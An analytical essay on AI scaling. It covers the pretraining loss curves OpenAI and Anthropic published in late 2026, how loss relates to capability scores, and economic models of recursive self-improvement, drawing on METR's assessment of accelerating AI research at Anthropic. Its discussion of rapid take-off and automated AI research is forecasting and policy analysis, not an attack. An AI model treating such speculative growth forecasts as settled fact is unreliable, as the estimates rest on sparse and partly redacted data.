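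Sutskever's remark about a plateau fairly described OpenAI's pretraining results in those years. It was less accurate as a forecast, since the company's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. His prediction that pretraining "as we know it" would end is too vague to score, because training on more synthetic text could count as either ending it or continuing it.

Altman was right that AI progress would continue, but he had not specified what would prove him wrong. Much of the progress in 2025 came from reasoning, so it did not refute the critics' complaint about larger pretraining runs. He made one forecast with a timeframe, writing on 12 February 2025 that GPT-5 would arrive in "weeks/months", and it arrived almost six months later.

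Forecasters who expected pretraining to pause and then return did best. According to tmychow, developers would return to it because long chains of reasoning are expensive to run, and a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach an answer. In a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits this view, though neither tmychow nor McGrew gave a date. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 but has not published its training compute, so outsiders cannot confirm the prediction.

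Lambert was too optimistic about timing. He wrote in February 2025 that within as little as a year, most models in use could be both fast and as large as GPT-4.5. Seven months later, Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

Some researchers still argue that progress is slowing, but they now use a different measure. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and finds that growth has already passed its fastest point. Even if that is correct, models would keep improving, though by smaller amounts, whereas Marcus had described them as stuck.

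### What outsiders could not know

To check whether Orion had missed the scaling law's prediction, an outsider would have needed the loss OpenAI predicted before the run and the loss the model reached. OpenAI preferred to test on its own internal code. This was a good test because the model could not have memorised code that had never been on the public internet, but nobody outside the company could repeat the measurement.

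Outsiders also didn't know GPT-4.5's size or training compute. Estimates of its size ranged from 4 trillion to 7 trillion parameters, and outsiders inferred the tenfold increase in compute partly from the model's name and price. Without knowing the true compute, a critic could not tell whether the model had fallen short of the curve or had used less compute than people assumed.

Even less was known about the other two companies. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, so the only evidence that it had improved too little for its size was one anonymous source. The report that Google was disappointed included no score, model size or loss. OpenAI did not publish its loss curve until November 2026, 21 months after it released GPT-4.5.

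## The loss curves published in late 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models back to GPT-3.5, which outsiders had lacked during the dispute over a scaling wall. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but has had no later training, such as reinforcement learning. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration", because the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands. He released them to support his proposal for common limits on loss. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December.

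The two curves resolve some questions left over from 2024. They also raise a new one, because OpenAI's loss hardly changed for almost three years and then began to drop quickly in 2026.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI tested every model on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Code is easier to predict than ordinary web text, so these losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.9. In the table, the values for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from the Japanese news page oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the other losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigns to the correct tokens, calculated from the loss on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

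| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that made major advances in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

The scaling formula has no special feature at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. That range includes 0.693, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2, but there is no reason for new abilities to appear when perplexity reaches a round number.

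Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This applies to the mathematics result, because Pachocki matched that ability to a loss after the fact. He made his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but "transformative" is too vague to score.

### The bend in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted the published losses with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. With t in years and the breakpoint t₀ in February 2026, the fit is

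L(t) = a − 0.022·t − 0.134·max(0, t − t₀)

where a is a constant. The last term is zero before the breakpoint, so the loss falls by 0.022 a year. Afterwards the two rates add up to 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model on OpenAI's chart. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, that model's loss is lower again than GPT-6.2's, so the fall continued beyond the last model in the fit.

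METR has since widened the estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier rate is hard to estimate because it depends on so few models. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.902, or roughly 0.004 a year. Measured from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 instead, the rate is 0.017 a year. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, the loss fell by 0.08.

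Even a fourfold speed-up greatly changes a forecast. Starting from 0.76, a model line that improved by 0.156 a year would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two years and nine months and 0.68 in more than three and a half years. Whether Pachocki's range is close therefore depends on what caused the bend and whether that cause will last.

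### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reports that the curve ends with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones, and it scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, in overall ability.

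These figures can't be used to rank the two companies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. oaoage reports that the slopes can be compared, but this is risky. Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts code into tokens that are 20% longer, with 20% more surprise in each. Its losses would be 20% higher and would fall by 20% more each year, even though its models predicted the code equally well. The ratio between a company's later and earlier slopes would stay the same, so a bend in one curve can still be compared with a bend in the other.

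METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Some of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve therefore comes from how little its loss improved earlier.

### Was the bend a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI itself calls the amount of held-out data small.

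The tokenizer is one possible source of error. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the newer o200k for GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it tends to split a text into fewer tokens. If it split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by almost 0.03 with no change in the quality of the predictions, which is more than a year's improvement at the earlier rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But OpenAI made that switch in 2024, so it cannot explain a bend in 2026 unless the company changed tokenizers again.

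The small size of the test set matters less than it might seem, because every model was tested on the same code. An unusually hard passage would have raised all their losses together and largely cancelled out in the comparison. A change in training that helped newer models with code could distort the trend, however. Ord also raised this possibility, noting that developers now put more emphasis on code when training their models. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from working out how much code to include in the training mix. Such a change would lower the loss on code by more than the loss on prose.

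Ivanov tested a version of this objection on models with public weights. He measured each base model's loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main results were about the same whichever one he used. This suggests that code is a fair stand-in for text in general, but he had no access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's curve doesn't resolve the question either, because it also shows loss on code. OpenAI could resolve it by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose.

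### Delayed improvements, more compute or faster research

In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months. OpenAI would therefore have had time to fix its problems, apply research it had not yet used and scale up on chips it had acquired in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving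 it out.

The loss figures fit this account well. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5 from February 2025. The first part of the fast fall therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level the company had already reached with a more expensive one. The improvement also looks less remarkable when averaged over the whole period. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in at most three years and eight months, or about 0.04 a year. This is about twice the earlier rate in METR's fit and a quarter of the later one. Since Anthropic's loss did not flatten in the same way, the long flat stretch in OpenAI's loss probably had causes inside OpenAI.

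More compute must have played some part, but OpenAI has not published how much it used. GPT-4.5 offers a rough check on whether compute alone could be enough. By outside estimates, it used ten times GPT-4's compute, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. METR's later line falls by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. At the rate implied by GPT-4.5, that would take three and a half tenfold increases, or more than 3,000 times the compute. Starting from GPT-4's level, that would be well over 100 times the estimated compute of Grok 4, which is not believable.

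However, GPT-4.5 may be a poor basis for comparison. If the Chinchilla exponent applies to OpenAI's code and the loss floor is 0.5, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.78 takes only ten times the compute. The figure is about four times with a floor of 0.3 and about 28 times with a floor of 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI can choose between these figures, because the floor for this code is unknown and the exponent comes from web text. The obvious remedy is the plot of loss against training operations that Raschka requested.

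Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better methods and data mattered a good deal there. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations each, and often much less. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic thus produced far more capable models than GPT-4.5 with less than half its training compute, though McCandlish's statement doesn't show how OpenAI lowered its loss.

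The most consequential explanation is that researchers now find improvements faster, perhaps with help from AI. Pachocki thinks pretraining research could see an avalanche of fundamental advances as early as 2027, but this forecast isn't evidence of what caused the bend in 2026. Better evidence is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster that year, which OpenAI's past troubles alone can't explain, though Anthropic's speed-up is less certain than OpenAI's.

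These explanations lead to different forecasts. A backlog of delayed improvements can lower the loss only once, after which the yearly fall should shrink again. A scale-up on idle chips would end when those chips run out. Faster research would keep the loss falling at the new rate or faster. Nine months of data from a handful of models is not enough to distinguish a single large drop from a lasting change of slope. Until developers publish losses for their 2027 models, gw's explanation is the safer default.

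### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve partly to show what loss doesn't measure. The clearest examples are models with nearly equal losses but very different abilities. The OpenAI losses below were measured on OpenAI's code, and the three Claude models have similar losses on Anthropic's code.

| Model | Loss | Ability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
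| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal | 140 |

These scores appear to come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though they are easy to mistake for values on the public one. Kaplan's heading refers to "ECI trends", and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, simply calls 127 and 149 capability scores. But oaoage labels the index AECI, and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), distinguishes AECI from "ordinary ECI". Until Anthropic documents how the two scales relate, o3's 149 shouldn't be compared with the 154.7 that Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro on the public index.

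GPT-4o and o1 offer the best comparison. Their losses agree to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same base model. If so, the 15.5-point difference in their scores comes entirely from what happened after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible. None of this could show up in the loss, and Pachocki notes that written reasoning does not lower it. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses differ by only 0.002.

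GPT-4.5 shows that loss still matters. It scored 10 points above GPT-4o, the other model in the table that OpenAI didn't train to reason at length, and its loss was 0.028 lower. But o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 with a higher loss. Ranking the four models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, although it scored third, and would tie GPT-4o, the weakest model, with the second strongest.

A few pairs chosen to make a point can exaggerate it, so Ivanov's broader comparison is useful here. He took 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted

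ECI = a − b·L + c·t

where L is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, t is the release date, and a, b and c are constants. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It gives c = 6.9, so models with equal loss gained 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era. This is the source of his estimate that ability at a fixed loss improves about half as fast as the open frontier. Kaplan's pairs come from the period when reasoning models first appeared, and they make loss look less informative than it is in this larger sample.

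### Why the capability indices did not bend

The sudden fall in loss in 2026 has not so far produced a sudden rise in ability, and it need not do so if loss can change without a matching change in ability. METR looked for a corresponding bend in the ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI) and found none in either.

The gap is large if GPT-4.5 is a guide. At its rate of 10 points for a fall of 0.028, METR's fall of 0.12 would be worth more than 40 points in nine months. Ivanov cites a frontier trend from Epoch AI of 16.6 ECI points a year, or about 12 points in nine months. The comparison is crude because the first figure is in AECI points and rests on two models, but a difference of more than threefold should be visible.

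Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons, calls tools and corrects itself. A model that uses them better can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. The ECI and the MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both indices reflect improvements in token use as well as in text prediction, while the loss measures only text prediction.

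On this account, OpenAI changed how much lower loss and better use of tokens each contributed. For example, an index might rise by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, lower loss contributes 2 points and better use of tokens contributes 13. In the second, they contribute 10 and 5. The index rises in a straight line even though the loss curve bends sharply.

The explanation works only if one kind of progress slowed at about the time the other sped up. The two changes may be linked, since a company with limited chips and staff would cause both by shifting them from reinforcement learning to pretraining. If the changes were independent, the timing would be a suspicious coincidence. We would also expect no bend in ability if the bend in loss were partly an artefact, so the note does not resolve Ord's worry.

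The reverse happened in 2024, when ability began improving faster and loss did not. nostalgebraist finds that the yearly rise of the best ECI score roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. He suggests this may reflect the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, made a year later. That would explain Anthropic's faster gains more simply than a general acceleration of AI research would, but it would not explain the falling loss, which reinforcement learning leaves unchanged.

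Epoch AI also found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test that allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such a restricted setting. The result also fits the METR note, because better use of tokens should help less when attempts and tools are limited. A sharper check would be to give OpenAI's base models questions that they must answer without any reasoning. If the note is right, scores on those questions should have risen little from 2023 to 2025 and much faster since early 2026.

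### The 2024 dispute in hindsight

OpenAI's figures show that critics were largely right in 2024 about the company's pretraining. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Over the same period, OpenAI's models became far more capable. GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, scores 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the scale built by Ho and colleagues. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizon, that difference corresponds to tasks nearly 50 times as long. Sam Altman's "there is no wall" was correct about capability, while Ilya Sutskever's remark about a plateau correctly described OpenAI's pretraining loss. Gary Marcus was wrong to treat trouble with pretraining loss as proof that capability had stopped improving.

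Most of OpenAI's releases during the flat stretch were smaller than GPT-4, and the larger model it did train, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss. The flat stretch therefore does not show that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. Anthropic's loss kept falling through 2025, so the standstill was not industry-wide. It is still unknown whether Claude 3.5 Opus did worse than Anthropic had predicted, because a curve of loss against date cannot show this.

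The new figures allow a rough test of whether GPT-4.5 kept to the Chinchilla curve. A model has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor for OpenAI's code can be no higher than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss was at least 0.15. GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.034, at most 23% of the reducible part. The Chinchilla exponent predicts 30% for ten times the compute, so GPT-4.5 fell somewhat short of the curve, and by more if the true floor is lower. This is the first numerical hint that the disappointment of 2024 involved the loss as well as people's expectations. It is only a hint because the tokenizer changed between the two models, the tenfold figure is an outside estimate, and OpenAI may have fitted a flatter curve to its own code. Mark Chen's statement that GPT-4.5 matched the company's projections could still be true.

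## Can AI research offset its own diminishing returns?

If AI systems do part of the research that improves them, growth in effective compute no longer depends only on budgets, chips and human ingenuity. Better models help researchers find more efficient training methods faster. Those methods raise effective compute, which lowers the loss and produces better models again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and most forecasts of accelerating AI progress rely on it.

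Two kinds of diminishing returns work against the loop. Under the Chinchilla exponent, each doubling of effective compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. New ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before.

### Doublings of efficiency and of effort

Software efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Let r be the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is software efficiency and S is all the research done so far, then

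A ∝ S^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research per month. If r = 2, cumulative effort has to rise 1.41-fold to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. The AI researchers also work twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 0.71 times as long. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, and therefore twice as long. In general, the time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1) at each step.

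The table gives the months each doubling takes if the first takes 12.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 29 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the effective compute, or 6.5 doublings. With r = 2, the first halving takes about three years and the second takes four months. With r = 1, each halving takes 6.5 years. With r = 0.7, the first takes 17 years and the second takes more than a century. An r above 1 can therefore overcome both kinds of diminishing returns, even though the exponent of the loss curve stays the same.

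In theory, an r above 1 also implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 41 months for r = 2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay by Toby Ord, argues that such growth is harder to achieve than economic models suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop must shrink rapidly toward zero. If each generation of models takes three months to build, and successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, then 4, then 16, growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date.

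### When experiments are the bottleneck

The table assumes that research speed doubles whenever software efficiency does. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If one doubling in software efficiency brings p doublings in research speed, each efficiency doubling takes 2^(1/r − p) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up only if r·p is greater than 1.

If thinking and experiments contribute equally, research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. With a fixed supply of compute for experiments, p is then 0.5, and r has to exceed 2. Experiments could also limit research more severely. For example, if experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes the other half instantaneous, research becomes twice as fast. Better AI can't speed it up any further, so p falls to zero.

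*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. It also cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute. Better algorithms ease a shortage of compute by letting the same chips run more experiments of a given kind, but they help less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the newest models.

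### The economists' condition

Cunningham and the other eight economists behind the paper ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

(return to research) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

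Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research corresponds to r, and p is the product of the other two factors.

The paper sets r to 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. For the last factor, it finds that ECI scores rise about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). This is plausible because twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute would then add 16 points a year, close to the trend Epoch AI has measured. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

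Cunningham and colleagues have almost no data on the middle factor. As a rough check, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point, which implies a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

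However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness changed quickly. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of those 16 points, the recent return would be 15%, at the threshold. The economists think the return is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The value of r is just as uncertain. The table converts the collected estimates of software progress into values of r, assuming that research effort triples every year.

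| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the value used in the paper | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, Anson Ho's 2026 best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Ho's interval of twofold to fiftyfold implies an r between 0.6 and 3.6. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were growing tenfold a year, a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an r of only about 0.5.

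Even a feedback loop above the threshold might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency almost doubles, and further gains in the same part would add almost nothing. AI may also get much better at research whose results a computer can check without improving as fast at other work.

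### Naam's case against a rapid take-off

In September 2026 the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very fast progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the economists' model to illustrate the loop's strength, so his argument concerns how much each cycle adds as well as the shape of past progress.

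If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2, well below the economists' rough 0.56. With their other values unchanged, each ECI point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, and 16 points would raise it by 28% to 64%. That is far less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, but it is still believable for research as a whole, because writing code is only part of the work and people tend to overrate their own speed-up. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

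Naam also argues from trends, comparing measured progress with the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid take-off, and with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. He finds no sign of runaway acceleration, and argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

This part of his case depends on the choice of axes. A steady yearly rise in ECI scores seems to flatten when plotted against compute on a linear axis, and to accelerate sharply when converted into time horizons. So neither rising resource needs nor an explosive time-horizon curve settles whether a take-off will happen.

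This objection does not affect the estimate of the loop's strength. If Epoch AI halved the size of an ECI point, each point would raise research effort by half as much, but each gain in efficiency would bring twice as many points, so the product of the two would stay the same. Anyone who disputes Naam's factor of 5 to 10 therefore has to dispute his inputs.

### Why acceleration might not need r above 1

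Tom Davidson and his co-authors reply to sceptics with a model that adds economic feedback loops to the software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues adopt this approach, in which the strengths of the loops add up. If the software loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops need to supply only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. With Naam's estimate, they would have to supply 0.8 to 0.9. The economists expect these loops to be slower, because it takes time to turn revenue into working data centres.

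Progress can also speed up sharply for a while even if r stays below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note from the Alignment Forum whose model sets r at 0.7. In that model, full automation of AI research still produces 3.5 years of progress in its first year, with no growth in compute.

The earlier table shows how this can happen. Suppose the switch from human to AI researchers immediately makes research ten times faster. The intervals in the row for r = 0.7 shrink from 12, 16, 22, 29 and 39 months to a tenth of that, and all five doublings fit into the first year. Each doubling still takes longer than the last, so progress slows. But a 32-fold gain in efficiency within a year would be a rapid take-off by most people's standards. A sceptic therefore has to argue both that r is below 1 and that the initial jump in research speed will be small.

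### METR's assessment of Anthropic

About five weeks after Naam wrote that he saw no runaway acceleration, METR published the best outside evidence so far that progress at Anthropic had sped up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

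Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR limits its overall judgement to well-specified tasks and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

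METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of it, in late 2025. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

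Readers cannot check the attribution to AI because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which together are much of what an outsider would need to estimate r.

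Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the assessment to mean that there is no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, because its staff saw the evidence and METR took no payment. It also contradicts the forecast of at least one well-informed forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

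*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

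The public scores fit other explanations too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data match quite well with a one-time jump at Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If nostalgebraist is right to suspect that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training that OpenAI had adopted earlier, the speed-up is a poor basis for predicting how AI-assisted research will progress.

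Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, a doubled pace would not show that r·p exceeds 1. Better tools can double the speed of research in a loop too weak to sustain itself, just as full automation does in the example with r = 0.7. If acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even if the numbers of people and chips grew no faster than before.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

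METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. She starts from the growth of effective compute. If software supplies half to two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

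She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

Cotra thinks this could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also supports the opposite reading. If researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress, their speed must double more than three times for the pace to double once. Progress then compounds only if each new model speeds up researchers enormously.

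Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier because of this evidence. They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect AI to be good enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose its entire human research staff than lose the AI. In August the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Their update relies on METR's 80%, the figure with the least public evidence.

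### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of ratings is little data for a forecast that far ahead, especially since Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

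Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If people did as much as before and Claude's work made up 26% of the new total, output would be only 35% higher. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

Measuring code output gives a higher figure. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) converted the eightfold increase into a gain across a researcher's whole job. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic model gives a total output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times what it was before.

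Better measurements are getting harder to make. In February, METR (2026) reported that its randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers had become unreliable, mainly because more of them refused to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from it, so the trial likely understates the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

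### Data that would reveal r

The slope of a log-log plot of software efficiency against cumulative research effort is r. Anthropic has already shown METR its estimates of algorithmic progress, which provide the values for the vertical axis. Outsiders could make their own estimates if developers published the training compute of models released since 2024.

The horizontal axis is harder to measure because it must combine human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues propose weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending, since a company that spends efficiently will spend most on the inputs that matter most. No developer has published what it spends on running AI researchers. Without that figure, an analyst could mistake a jump in AI labour for an improvement in r.

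Measuring p requires an experiment inside a company. A developer could randomly assign research teams to models several ECI points apart, give them equal compute, and compare their progress over a few months. If r is 1, a gain of more than 15% in research output per ECI point would put the loop above the threshold. An easier option from the economists' list is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, compute is the bottleneck, and even an r well above 1 might not be enough.

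## From capability to economic value

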